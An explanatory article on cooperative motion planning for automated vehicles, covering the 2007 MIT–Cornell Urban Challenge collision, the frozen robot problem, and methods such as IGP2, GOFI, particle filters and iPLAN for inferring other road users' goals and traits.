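# Cooperative planning for automated vehicles that infer the intent of other road users

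## Why predicting other drivers first and planning second can fail

An automated vehicle has to choose its motion while the people around it choose theirs. In cooperative planning, a branch of motion planning, the vehicle doing the planning (the ego vehicle) estimates other road users' intent, meaning what they are trying to do, such as reach an exit, change lanes or give way. No sensor measures intent directly. The ego vehicle also allows for how others will respond to it and looks for a motion that works reasonably well for everyone involved. The most common software design first forecasts where everyone else will go, then plans the ego vehicle's path around that forecast. An early and unusually well documented accident shows what such a design can miss.

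### The collision between Talos and Skynet

On 3 November 2007, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held its Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, on the streets of a decommissioned air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven full-sized driverless vehicles shared the streets with each other and with Ford Tauruses driven by people. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Talos, a Land Rover, and Cornell's Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe, collided at low speed. Both had minor scrapes and finished the race. The two teams then compared their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the accident from each car's perspective.

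Skynet reached the junction first and got stuck. Its software represented the lane as a polygon drawn through DARPA's GPS waypoints, and on this tight turn concrete barriers took up much of the polygon, so small errors in the laser readings made the way ahead look blocked. Then a phantom obstacle appeared, and Skynet braked, reversed and waited. Talos came up from behind and should have queued, but a bug in its map software had made the lane 3 m too wide, so it pulled out to pass on the left. Just then a slight change in the sensor data made Skynet's path look open again. Skynet moved off at about 1.5 m/s while Talos was turning right, close in front of it, to line up with the exit lane.

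Talos did not predict this movement because its software classed Skynet as a cluster of static objects. The obstacle detector began tracking an object as moving only above 3 m/s. The MIT team had set that threshold high because walls and parked cars can seem to move as the sensor's viewpoint shifts. If Skynet had been going faster than the threshold, Talos would have marked the ground in front of Skynet as off limits and yielded. Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon. Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object one second before the impact, when it had barriers on one side and Talos on the other and no room to avoid the collision.

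The joint report names three contributing factors:

1. Both cars had trouble matching sensor readings to objects, which produced Skynet's phantom obstacle and left Talos unable to detect slow-moving vehicles.
2. Both failed to anticipate the other vehicle's intent.
3. Both planners gave too much weight to lane boundaries and too little to the nearness of another vehicle.

The second factor alone probably does not explain the crash, since a better tracker on Talos or a wider polygon on Skynet might have prevented it. But Fletcher and colleagues point out that even perfect vehicle detection reveals only a vehicle's current trajectory, and Skynet at rest looked much like the parked cars Talos had driven past in the qualifying rounds.

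Two close calls on the same day show more clearly the problem of not inferring another driver's intent. At one junction Talos gave way to Odin, another team's car, which stopped as it entered the intersection. Talos's software judged danger by time to contact, which is infinite for a stationary car, so Talos set off. Odin set off too, and Talos had to brake and swerve hard to the left. Much the same happened later with a third car, Ben, during a left turn. A human driver would wonder why the other car had stopped and whether it was about to go, and people often settle this by eye contact. DARPA later reported that its traffic drivers, unnerved by being unable to make eye contact with the robots, had started watching their front wheels. The two teams hoped that vehicles might one day communicate their intent by sending each other messages.

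### Perception, prediction, planning, control

Both cars used versions of a four-step process that is still standard. Perception turns readings from cameras, lasers and radar into objects with positions and speeds. Prediction extends each object's motion a few seconds into the future. Planning searches for a path that makes progress and stays clear of the predicted positions. Control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

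Talos predicted motion by marking a strip of forbidden ground ahead of each moving object, with a longer strip for a faster object. On a road, the strip followed the lane. Inside a junction, the software looked for the exit that best matched the object's direction and drew a second strip towards it, a crude guess at intent. The planner then grew a tree of random candidate paths, each ending in a safe stop, and sent the best one to the controller ten times a second. Skynet's planner also started afresh ten times a second. Planning several seconds ahead, carrying out only the first fraction of the plan and then planning again is called receding-horizon planning, and nearly every planner uses some form of it.

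Prediction has improved a great deal since 2007, and many current systems use neural networks that give several possible futures for each road user. The connection between prediction and planning has changed less. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) still describes motion prediction as supplying inputs to the planner in typical architectures. *CoPlanner* (2025) describes the traditional version, known as predict-then-plan, in which the forecasts come first and the planner treats them as fixed. This approach is practical because one team can build and score the predictor while another works on the planner. However, a fixed forecast leaves little room for feedback between the ego vehicle and other road users.

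### A gap that never opens

Suppose the ego vehicle has to merge into a line of traffic moving at 4 m/s. It is 5 m long and its planner requires 2 m of clear road at each end, so it needs a 9 m gap. The drivers in the line keep 6 m between bumpers. The predictor forecasts that they will continue to do so, and this forecast is correct as long as the ego vehicle stays in its own lane. No gap reaches 9 m, so every merging path in the planner's search comes too close to a predicted car, and the ego vehicle waits.

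Now suppose that the ego vehicle signals and edges towards the line, and the driver behind the chosen gap slows by 1 m/s for 3 s. The gap grows from 6 m to 9 m, and the ego vehicle fits. This delays the other driver by less than a second. But that driver slows down only in response to the merge, so a forecast computed before the ego vehicle has a plan cannot include the slowdown.

Let *x* be the ego vehicle's plan, *y* the motion of everyone else, and *C(x, y)* the resulting cost, counting both delay and the risk of collision. Predict-then-plan fixes a forecast *ŷ* and picks the *x* that minimises *C(x, ŷ)*. But *y* depends on *x*, so the planner should minimise *C(x, y(x))*. In the merging example, *ŷ* equals *y*(wait), so the planner judges every other plan by a forecast that is exact for waiting. Making the forecast more accurate would not fix this, because it would still predict 6 m gaps.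 Checking the forecast afterwards would not reveal the error either, since the ego vehicle did wait and the gaps did stay at 6 m.

Replanning ten times a second does not solve this problem. It helps the planner detect almost at once when a driver leaves 9 m unprompted, but nothing leads the planner to make the move that prompts a driver to leave room. A predictor trained on real traffic may help a little, because its recordings include drivers who let others in, so it may give some probability to the gap opening. However, it gives the same probability whether the ego vehicle is about to edge over or sit still. Removing that limitation requires an ego-conditioned prediction, which is a separate forecast for each plan the ego vehicle might follow.

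### The frozen robot problem

The waiting car is a small case of the frozen robot problem, in which a planner fails to move because every path looks unsafe under its forecasts, even though a usable path exists. Trautman and Krause (2010) called it the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*, their work on robots among pedestrians. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, also count needless manoeuvres as freezing, such as oscillating between two directions.

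Nearly every study of robots moving among people before 2010 predicted people's movements first and planned the robot's second, according to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017). When this approach failed, the natural explanation was that the predictions were too vague. If a robot assumes that each pedestrian keeps a roughly constant velocity, its uncertainty about their positions grows with each time step, and the regions where they might be soon cover the whole floor. Researchers therefore built more precise models of individual pedestrians or capped the uncertainty by hand.

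*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, gives the fullest argument for why better forecasts are not enough. The argument starts with a robot that knows every pedestrian's path in advance. The expected cost of a robot path is then its cost given those fixed paths, and the robot has to find a way through whatever space they leave free. Adding people to the same floor shrinks that space, so the cost of even the best robot path goes up. Uncertainty about where people will go can only raise the cost further, because it spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor. Better forecasts can therefore lower the cost only to the perfect-forecast level, which is already too high in a dense enough crowd.

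People do get through such crowds, and the thesis attributes this to joint collision avoidance, in which each person shifts a little to make room for the others. In its simplest example, several people walk shoulder to shoulder towards a robot. A predict-then-plan robot treats them as a moving wall and takes a wide detour, although they would have parted to let it through.

Trautman tested robot planners over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. A planner that modelled the robot and the diners as making room for each other performed about as well as a human operator steering by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing can make a robot dangerous as well as slow, because a robot that doesn't expect people to make room resorts to highly evasive moves. In one run, the robot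 hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

It is unclear how far this applies to cars, because the proof depends on density and roads are usually less crowded than a cafeteria. However, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that the problem can also occur without extreme crowding, and give the example of an autonomous vehicle creeping across an intersection. In their main example, a robot and a pedestrian meet at a doorway wide enough for both. The robot predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, so it dodges, although the pedestrian would probably have moved over a little. Lanes have the same effect as doorways because they confine everyone to a narrow strip, so one driver who keeps a 6 m gap can block the ego vehicle as completely as a dense crowd would.

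A planner that instead assumed everyone would give way to the robot would never freeze. Trautman rejects this assumption because it treats the crowd as something the robot fully controls, which would make the robot overaggressive and possibly dangerous. In the merging example, the car would steer into a 6 m gap as though the other driver had already given way.

### Evidence from simulated driving

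Both errors turn up in a comparison by Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. They built five planners on the same predictor and the same search method, so that the main difference lay in how forecast and plan connect, and ran them in simulated traffic where some drivers were cooperative and others were not. In a merge into an occupied adjacent lane, predict-then-plan completed 37.5% of its attempts. Three simpler forms of ego-conditioned planning completed between 56% and 63%, and the full new method 75%. (The paper gives 20 runs per scenario, but these percentages fit 16.)

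The ranking was different on a motorway-style on-ramp. Predict-then-plan took 11.5 s per merge and collided in 10% of runs, while the new method took 8.3 s and had no collisions. The three simpler ego-conditioned planners collided in 15% to 25% of runs because they overestimated the chance that the approaching car would yield. With 20 runs, 10% is only two crashes, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The pattern still fits the argument that planners lose time and miss merges when they ignore their influence on other drivers, and collide when they overestimate it.

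*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are awkward for critics of predict-then-plan. The study took several planners that integrate prediction with planning and replaced their learned forecasts with perfect knowledge of what the other vehicles would do. Driving hardly improved, and on a set of 80 difficult, highly interactive scenarios it got worse. One integrated planner, DTPP, fell from 37 points out of 100 to 25. PDM-Closed, a simple sequential planner that assumes every other vehicle keeps its current velocity, beat all of the integrated planners. It scored 92 on a large set of ordinary scenarios, where the best integrated planner scored 81, and 42 on the difficult set.

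A planner that makes a crude forecast first and plans second can perform well. It does need some forecast, since PDM-Closed's score on the ordinary scenarios dropped to about 40 when the researchers removed its forecasts. Beyond that, performance was often limited by the paths a planner considered. Many of the learned planners never proposed a good path, and no forecast will make a planner change lanes if it never considers doing so. When Distelzweig and colleagues gave the sequential planner more candidate paths, including ones into neighbouring lanes, its score on the difficult scenarios rose from 42 to 64.

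This limits the case against predict-then-plan but does not overturn it. The ordinary scenarios involve little interaction, and simple lane-following solves many of them. The study also has no result for PDM-Closed with a perfect forecast in traffic that reacted to it, because what the other cars would do depended on a plan that the planner had not yet chosen. *Driving is a Game* (2025) is roughly right that predict-then-plan methods do well in structured traffic but tend to be overly conservative where drivers adapt to one another.

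### States, beliefs and simulated drivers

Planners that try to do better share the concepts of state, action and reward. The state is everything that matters about the situation at one moment, such as positions, speeds and intents. An action is something the ego vehicle can do next, such as braking or edging over. A reward is a number assigned to each step, such as a small gain for progress or a very large penalty for a collision. The planner looks for the course of action with the highest expected total reward. Some planners instead minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

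In the merge, part of the state is hidden because the ego vehicle cannot see whether the driver behind the gap is willing to slow down. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models sequential decisions when some of the state is hidden. It specifies the states, actions and rewards, as well as how likely each next state is after an action and how likely each sensor reading is in each state. The planner keeps a belief, a set of probabilities over what it cannot see, and updates it as readings come in. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% belief that the driver will yield. If 80% of drivers who intend to yield slow down at this point, compared with 20% of other drivers, then seeing the car slow raises the belief to 80%.

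A planner cannot solve a POMDP exactly in real traffic, since it would have to evaluate every action after every possible series of observations. Monte Carlo tree search is a common way to approximate the solution. The planner draws one possible intent from its belief, simulates a sequence of actions and responses a few seconds ahead, and adds up the reward. It uses the result to update its estimate of each action in the sequence. The next simulation favors actions that have done well so far, while still sometimes trying neglected ones. When planning time runs out, the ego vehicle takes the best-scoring first action and the search begins again.

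Such simulations need some rule for how other drivers behave. The most widely used is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 as a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead:

acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s\**/*s*)²], with *s\** = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *v* is the driver's speed, *v*₀ the speed the driver would like on an empty road, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *s\** the gap the driver wants. The wanted gap is the sum of a standstill distance *s*₀, the speed multiplied by a time headway *T*, and an extra amount that depends on Δ*v*, the rate at which the driver is closing on the car ahead. The constants *a* and *b* are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking. With a standstill distance of 2 m and a headway of 1 s, a driver following at a steady 4 m/s wants a gap of 6 m, as in the line of traffic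 in the merging example. The formula has no term for a car in the next lane, so a driver who follows it keeps the 6 m gap however long the ego vehicle signals, and brakes for the ego vehicle only once the simulation counts it as the car ahead.

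## What an intent is and how a car infers it

In the merging example, the ego vehicle's chances of merging depend on what the driver behind the gap wants. That driver may be heading for an exit 500 m ahead, be about to change lanes, like plenty of room, or be willing to let in anyone who moves first. Researchers have used the word "intent" for all of these, although they last for different lengths of time and show up differently in how a car moves.

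### Goals, manoeuvres, traits and conditional intents

*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) sorts 200 published driver models by what they estimate. It uses "intention" for what a driver is trying to do and "trait" for whatever shapes how the driver does it, such as skill, style or tiredness. Both a goal, such as reaching an exit, and a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, are intents in this sense. Knowing the goal lets a planner forecast further ahead. A planner that detects a lane change can forecast the next few seconds, but if it can tell that the driver is changing lanes to reach an exit, it can also forecast the braking and the turn that follow.

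A driver's traits carry over from one goal to the next. A timid driver and an aggressive one may want the same exit but will leave different gaps to other cars. Traits and goals are not always easy to separate, because a driver who overtakes may have planned to do so or may simply prefer a high speed. Brown and colleagues point out that a single reward function, fitted to someone's driving, can represent both traits and goals.

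A conditional intent is a readiness to do something if another road user acts first, such as slowing down if the car alongside pulls out. It is the hardest of the four to infer by watching. While the ego vehicle stays in its lane, a driver who would let it in and a driver who would not may both keep a 6 m gap, so their recorded motion is identical. The planner can start from how often drivers yield in general, but it has little evidence about this driver until the ego vehicle acts.

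An intent differs from a forecast path, which is a list of positions and times. One intent can produce many paths, so *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives each intent several "modes", such as yielding by braking gradually or suddenly, and adds up the evidence for all the modes of an intent. Without the sudden mode, a driver who yielded late and hard would look like one who was not yielding. A path can also fit several intents, as when a car slows before a junction. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between intent and path to the ego vehicle's own movements. Its planner assumes that other drivers respond to the intent a car's path expresses and much less to its exact shape, so one forecast of their response can be used for many similar paths.

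### Drivers who have not decided

These definitions assume that the driver has an intent to infer. Suppose a driver is approaching a fork and has not chosen a branch. A planner that gives each branch a 50% probability is right, and further observation will not improve that estimate until the driver decides. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) distinguishes uncertainty that learning can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot, and counts drivers' internal states as reducible. That is reasonable when the driver has already chosen but wrong when the driver is undecided, in which case a planner that slows down to gather more evidence may gain no information from the delay.

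Drivers also change their minds. Brown and colleagues report that most motion prediction models hold each driver's intent and traits fixed over the forecast period. They also warn that estimators that update a running belief can be slow to discount old evidence. Suppose such an estimator assigns a 99.9% probability to a driver staying behind a slow car, and the driver then starts to overtake. If each new reading is four times as likely from an overtaking driver as from one staying behind, the estimator needs five readings to bring that probability down to about 50%.

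One remedy is to allow for a change of intent at every step. Schulz, Hirsenkorn and colleagues, in *Estimation of Collective Maneuvers through Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, assume a 10% chance that a driver switches manoeuvre between one time step and the next. With that allowance, the 99.9% belief falls to 32% after two readings. The drawback is that the estimator can never begin a step more than 90% certain of a driver's manoeuvre, even if the driver has been following the same car for ten minutes. Estimating intent afresh from only the last few readings also stops old readings from outweighing new ones, but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

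### Who goes first

Some intents describe what several drivers will do together. Suppose car A is stuck behind slow car B on a two-lane road while car C approaches from the other direction. A can stay behind B, overtake before C arrives, or wait for C to pass and then overtake. Whether A overtakes before C arrives also depends on C, which could brake or speed up. Schulz's team at BMW and the Technical University of Munich calls each of these options a collective manoeuvre.

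The definition of a manoeuvre comes from topology. Two joint motions of the same cars count as the same manoeuvre if one can be changed gradually into the other without a collision along the way. A small change in car A's speed doesn't change the manoeuvre. No gradual change leads from A passing B first to C passing B first, because somewhere in between A and C would have to occupy the same stretch of road at once. The software uses a simplified version based on lanes and the order of the cars, because drivers take turns even where the road is wide enough for three cars side by side.

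For each collective manoeuvre, the software plans a trajectory for all the cars together, minimising their combined cost and giving double weight to cars with right of way. It then compares the measured positions with each joint plan and updates the probability of each manoeuvre. In simulation, its most probable manoeuvre was correct in 85% of time steps when overtaking and 96% when merging. Choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest planned cost was correct in 54% and 66%. In about nine in ten of the overtaking errors, the software confused staying behind with overtaking later, which look similar at first. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the simulated drivers followed the software's own joint plans with some noise added.

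The collective description keeps a planner from assigning too much probability to combinations of intents that make no sense. Suppose two cars meet where only one can pass, and a planner gives each car a 50% chance of going first. If it treats the two intents as independent, it also assigns a 25% chance to both going and a 25% chance to neither going. A belief over collective manoeuvres would put nearly all of the probability on one car or the other going first. However, both may go when the drivers read the situation differently, as when Talos and Odin set off together at the Urban Challenge. Each driver really has an expectation about how the group will sort itself out, and a planner that assumes all drivers share the same expectation will miss the dangerous cases.

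### Working backwards from a drive to its goal

For goals, the clearest method is inverse planning. The software works out how a sensible driver would have driven towards each possible goal, then compares the results with what the driver actually did. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, built a system of this kind, IGP2, at the University of Edinburgh and the British self-driving company Five AI. For each nearby car, IGP2 goes through five steps:

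1. It lists possible goals from the map, such as the visible end of the car's road and of each connecting road.
2. It plans the best drive to each goal from the place where the ego vehicle first observed the car.
3. It plans a second drive to each goal, which copies what the car has done so far and continues in the best way from there.
4. It gives both drives a reward, which is lower for long travel times, jerky motion, tight curves and driving too close to the car ahead.
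5. It turns the difference in reward into a likelihood and combines this with the prior probability of the goal.

The likelihood of the observed drive is

*L* = exp(*β*(*r*ₒ − *r*\*))

where *r*ₒ is the reward of the drive that starts with the observed motion and *r*\* is the reward of the best drive. Bayes' rule then multiplies *L* by the prior for each goal and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the driver has done exactly what a goal calls for, the two rewards are equal and *L* is 1. With *β* = 1, each point of lost reward multiplies *L* by about 0.37.

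Earlier goal-based methods gave confident predictions only when a car stayed quite close to a planned path. IGP2 compares the rewards of two drives, so it doesn't rule out a goal when the driver strays from the ideal path, provided that the detour reduces the reward only slightly. It doesn't penalise distant goals either, because both drives cover the same distance.

Yielding is hard to represent in this scheme because a driver doesn't yield in order to get somewhere. IGP2 handles it with a "stopping goal". If a car stops behind a queue and leaves a gap at a junction, its behaviour is hard to explain by any goal further on. IGP2 then adds the car's current position as a possible goal, assigns it most of the probability, and treats this as an invitation to merge.

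Albrecht and colleagues ran IGP2 in four simulated scenarios, with 100 random variations of each. The probability of the true goal rose as evidence accumulated in every one. In two scenarios the researchers deleted an entire lane change from the observed motion, and IGP2 still recognised the goal. The same search method also drove the ego vehicle with simpler forecasts, which gave these average driving times in seconds:

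| Scenario | IGP2 | Others keep constant speed | Always wait for priority traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead is about to exit | 5.97 | 6.04 | 6.01 |
| Junction with a car waiting to turn | 7.24 | 9.80 | 12.89 |
| Roundabout | 8.54 | 10.49 | 10.90 |
| Merge in front of a stopped car | 10.83 | 12.83 | 16.78 |

Knowing the other car's goal saves time at the junction. A car on the main road slows and stops, which would be irrational unless it wanted to turn across the oncoming lane. The turning car has to wait for an oncoming car, which gives the ego vehicle time to pull out. The constant-speed planner does not pull out until the turning car has almost stopped. In the first scenario, every planner changes lanes anyway, so knowing the goal saves almost no time.

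A variant that planned only for each driver's most likely goal was slightly faster at the roundabout and the merge. When the researchers made the other car slow down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerate straight on, the variant collided in 2–3% of runs. The full system, which also considered the less likely goals, had no collisions.

These tests were run in favourable conditions, since the simulated drivers chose from the same library of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to explain them, and a simulated detector gave 90% probability to each car's true manoeuvre. The results show that inverse planning works when drivers behave roughly as it assumes. Tests on recorded traffic offer some support for goal recognition more generally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022) describes GRIT, a later method from the same Edinburgh group that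 learns decision trees from recorded trajectories. In four urban scenes from two datasets, GRIT recognised goals about as accurately as deep learning did, and its trees are simple enough for engineers to verify formally.

IGP2 also treats the goals of different cars as independent, as Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022) state in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language*. This is sensible for exits, since one driver's destination rarely depends on another's, but less so for deciding who goes first.

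Intent is harder to infer for pedestrians and cyclists than for drivers. Lanes limit a driver to a few goals and make the best way to reach each one obvious. A pedestrian can turn round or cross almost anywhere, and a cyclist can leave the lane, so they have more possible goals and the best route depends on personal preference. IGP2 was tested only on vehicles, and Brown and colleagues also limited their review to vehicles, so accuracy figures for drivers are weak evidence of accuracy for pedestrians and cyclists.

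### How much one slowdown proves

Suppose a car approaches a junction where 80% of traffic goes straight on and 20% turns, and it begins to slow down. For a driver going straight on, slowing wastes time, and the observed drive falls 3 points short of the best one. For a driver who is about to turn, the shortfall is only 0.5, because the turn requires a lower speed anyway. With *β* = 1, the calculation is:

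- straight on: 0.8 × exp(−3) ≈ 0.040
- turning: 0.2 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.121

Turning accounts for 0.121 of a total of 0.161, so the belief that the car will turn rises from 20% to about 75%.

The constant *β* sets how closely the software assumes people stick to the best way of driving. With *β* = 0.2, it assumes that drivers often slow down for no reason. The two products become 0.439 and 0.181, and the estimated probability of a turn reaches only 29%. The planner now predicts that the car will go straight on, even though the driver's behavior is the same. The two outcomes are equally likely when *β* is about 0.55.

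IGP2 uses *β* = 1, but this value can only be interpreted alongside the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying *β* by ten. The inferred probabilities also depend on the priors. IGP2's tests gave every goal the same prior, which would raise the 75% in this example to 92%. If a planner uses these probabilities to decide whether to pull out, someone needs to check them against real traffic. About three-quarters of the cars that it gives a 75% chance of turning should turn.

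### Braking for someone the ego vehicle cannot see

Now suppose the car slowed for a pedestrian who is about to walk out in front of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle is in the next lane, and the car blocks its view of the pedestrian. The calculation still gives a 75% probability to a turn, because it treats braking as wasteful for any driver going straight on, even though this driver had no choice. Raising *β* would only increase the probability wrongly given to a turn.

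Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, extended IGP2 to deal with this problem. Their algorithm, Goal and Occluded Factor Inference (GOFI), repeats the inverse planning for every combination of a goal and a possible hidden object, then applies Bayes' rule to the combinations. In their tests, they gave a hidden object a prior of 10%. If we use the same prior for the pedestrian, and assume that braking costs the driver nothing when there is a pedestrian to brake for, the example comes out like this:

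| Explanation | Prior | Reward shortfall | Belief after the car slows (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, no pedestrian | 72% | 3 | 15% |
| Turning, no pedestrian | 18% | 0.5 | 45% |
| Straight on, pedestrian | 8% | 0 | 33% |
| Turning, pedestrian | 2% | 0 | 8% |

The estimated probability of a turn drops from 75% to 53%, and that of a pedestrian rises from 10% to 41%. The ego vehicle can therefore use the other car's braking as evidence about a part of the road it cannot observe.

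The planner has to estimate the goal and the hidden object together. The belief that the car is going straight on and that there is a pedestrian is 33%. Multiplying the overall belief for each, 47% and 41%, gives only 19%, because it ignores that a pedestrian is the best explanation of why a car going straight on would brake.

The belief gives a 41% chance of a pedestrian, so about four in ten simulations in GOFI's Monte Carlo tree search contain one. Even a few simulated collisions make braking the better choice, because each carries a large penalty. A planner that acted only on the most likely explanation, that the car is turning and the road is clear, would keep going.

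Hanna and colleagues tested GOFI in four simulated scenarios, including one with a pedestrian hidden by a car and one with an oncoming vehicle hidden by a building. GOFI finished more runs without a collision than either a goals-only version or a version that used only the most likely explanation. In one scenario, the goals-only version assigned a high probability to the wrong goal. The ego vehicle could not detect the hidden objects at all in these runs, which is an unusually severe test. The researchers then repeated three scenarios and let it detect the objects once they came into view. GOFI avoided every collision in these later runs. The other two versions did better than before but still had some collisions, partly because the planner made a new decision only once a second.

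GOFI's account also gives a reason to doubt IGP2's interpretation of a stopped car as an invitation. The driver may be waiting to turn, without signalling, because of an oncoming car that a building hides from the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle treats the stop as an invitation, it might drive out in front of the oncoming car.

GOFI has drawbacks. When there was no hidden object, it gave the true goal a lower probability than the goals-only version did, because it also had to allow for a hidden object. The probability it gave to a hidden object then returned to the 10% prior and stayed there, because normal driving by one car does not prove that a blind spot is empty. Computation also grows quickly with the number of blind spots. Each one may or may not contain something, so four blind spots give 16 combinations. With three goals and two plans for each pairing of a goal and a combination,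 the software needs 96 plans to interpret one car, although it can compute them in parallel. Someone also has to list the possible hidden objects in advance, so a driver who brakes for a reason that isn't on the list, such as a dropped phone, will still mislead the planner.

### Inferring how someone drives

Traits need a different method because there is no short list of destinations to plan towards. A driver's preferred time gap to the car ahead might be anywhere from 0.8 s to 2.3 s. The usual approach is to find the parameter values with which a driver model best reproduces the driver's behaviour.

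In the Intelligent Driver Model, the headway *T* is one of these parameters. The drivers in the merging example have an aggressive headway of 1.0 s, which leaves too little room for the ego vehicle. At the same speed, a timid driver with *T* = 2.0 s wants a gap of 10 m, which is enough. The ego vehicle can therefore fit in front of the timid driver even if that driver doesn't intend to yield. A gap may also open slowly just because a timid driver is returning to a comfortable distance.

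Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, estimated such parameters in a freeway experiment testing whether knowing them helps a planner. They combined the Intelligent Driver Model with a lane-changing model called MOBIL. In MOBIL, a driver changes lanes if the acceleration they gain, plus *p* times the change in their neighbours' acceleration, exceeds a threshold, and the driver behind them in the new lane would not have to brake too hard. The number *p* is a politeness factor between 0 and 1. It is related to social value orientation, which expresses the weight on other people's outcomes as an angle.

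They estimated the parameters with a particle filter. The filter keeps a large collection of guesses about each driver, called particles, and each particle is a complete set of parameter values with a weight. At every time step, the filter draws a new collection in proportion to the weights, so good guesses multiply and bad ones die out. It simulates one step of driving with each guess, adding some random noise to the acceleration. It then gives each guess a new weight according to how close its simulated speed *v̂* came to the measured speed *v*:

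weight = exp(−(*v* − *v̂*)² / 2*σ*²)

where *σ* is the size of the noise. If the guess put the car in the wrong lane, the filter lowers the weight further. It also makes small random changes to 10% of the new guesses, because otherwise the collection could shrink to copies of a few early favourites.

For example, an automated vehicle might start with two equally weighted guesses about a driver, timid and aggressive. The driver is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 m behind another car at the same speed. If both guesses assume a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and a desired speed of 30 m/s, a timid driver wants a 22 m gap and brakes at about 1.7 m/s², while an aggressive driver wants only 12 m and speeds up at about 0.5 m/s². Half a second later, the model predicts 9.1 m/s for the timid driver and 10.3 m/s for the aggressive one. If the measured speed is 10.1 m/s and *σ* is 0.5 m/s, the aggressive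 guess gets 86% of the weight.

Half a second of driving was enough because the two drivers would respond very differently to that gap. If the car ahead were 100 m away, their accelerations would differ by only 0.05 m/s², and the filter would gain almost no information. A trait can be inferred only in situations where it affects how someone drives, so an ego vehicle may have a fairly precise estimate of a driver's preferred speed but no information about how that driver reacts to a merging car.

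Sunberg and colleagues also tried giving each particle a single number for aggressiveness that determines all the other parameters. A single observation of a driver's speed then provides some evidence about the driver's politeness. This speeds up learning if fast drivers are less polite, but leads to wrong estimates if they are not.

Later work used recorded human driving. *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (2020) used a particle filter to estimate two parameters of a randomised Intelligent Driver Model, and compared the result with rule-based and neural network models on two real driving datasets. It assumed that each driver's parameters stay fixed, so it cannot represent a driver who starts out patient and then gets frustrated. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) explains that parameters are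 fitted to people because simulated cars avoid collisions with almost any values but may not drive much like humans. Brown and colleagues found that almost all the trait models they reviewed kept a single best guess for each driver, with no measure of how wrong it might be.

### Learning to infer intent from data

The methods so far require a person to specify the goals, rewards or driver model. A neural network can instead learn its own summary of what other drivers intend to do, but it is hard to tell whether it has. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on earlier findings that driving datasets consist mostly of straight, uneventful driving, where the ego vehicle's speed and position are often enough to produce a high score. A planner can therefore do well in simulation while largely ignoring the other cars. A more informative test is to remove the part of the network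 that infers intent and measure what changes.

In *iPLAN*, Wu, Chandra and colleagues (2023) ran this test on an early system. They trained cars on a simulated highway by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each car learned separately and could not communicate with the others. One part of its network compresses a neighbour's recent movements into a list of numbers that represents driving style. This estimate changes gradually, since people do not become aggressive from one second to the next. Another part uses the style estimates and the current positions of nearby cars to produce a second list, which describes each neighbour's immediate response to the traffic.

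The two lists roughly follow the division between trait and intent, but the numbers in them have no labels. Wu and colleagues trained both lists to help predict the neighbours' later movements, so a given number may not correspond to aggressiveness or anything else an engineer could name.

In "chaotic" traffic, with 30% aggressive and 30% conservative drivers, 67.8% of iPLAN's cars reached the end of a run without a collision. The success rate was 42.5% for the same kind of learner without the inference and 19.7% for QMIX, a method that trains all the cars together. The "48.1% higher success rate" over QMIX in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the estimate of immediate responses, which gave a success rate of 61.9% on its own. The style estimate alone gave 35.3%, which is lower than with no inference. Adding it to the estimate of immediate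 responses raised the success rate by about 6 points, but the margin of error on each figure was also about 6 points, and in milder traffic it added nothing. About a third of iPLAN's cars still crashed in chaotic traffic, so it was far from ready for the road.

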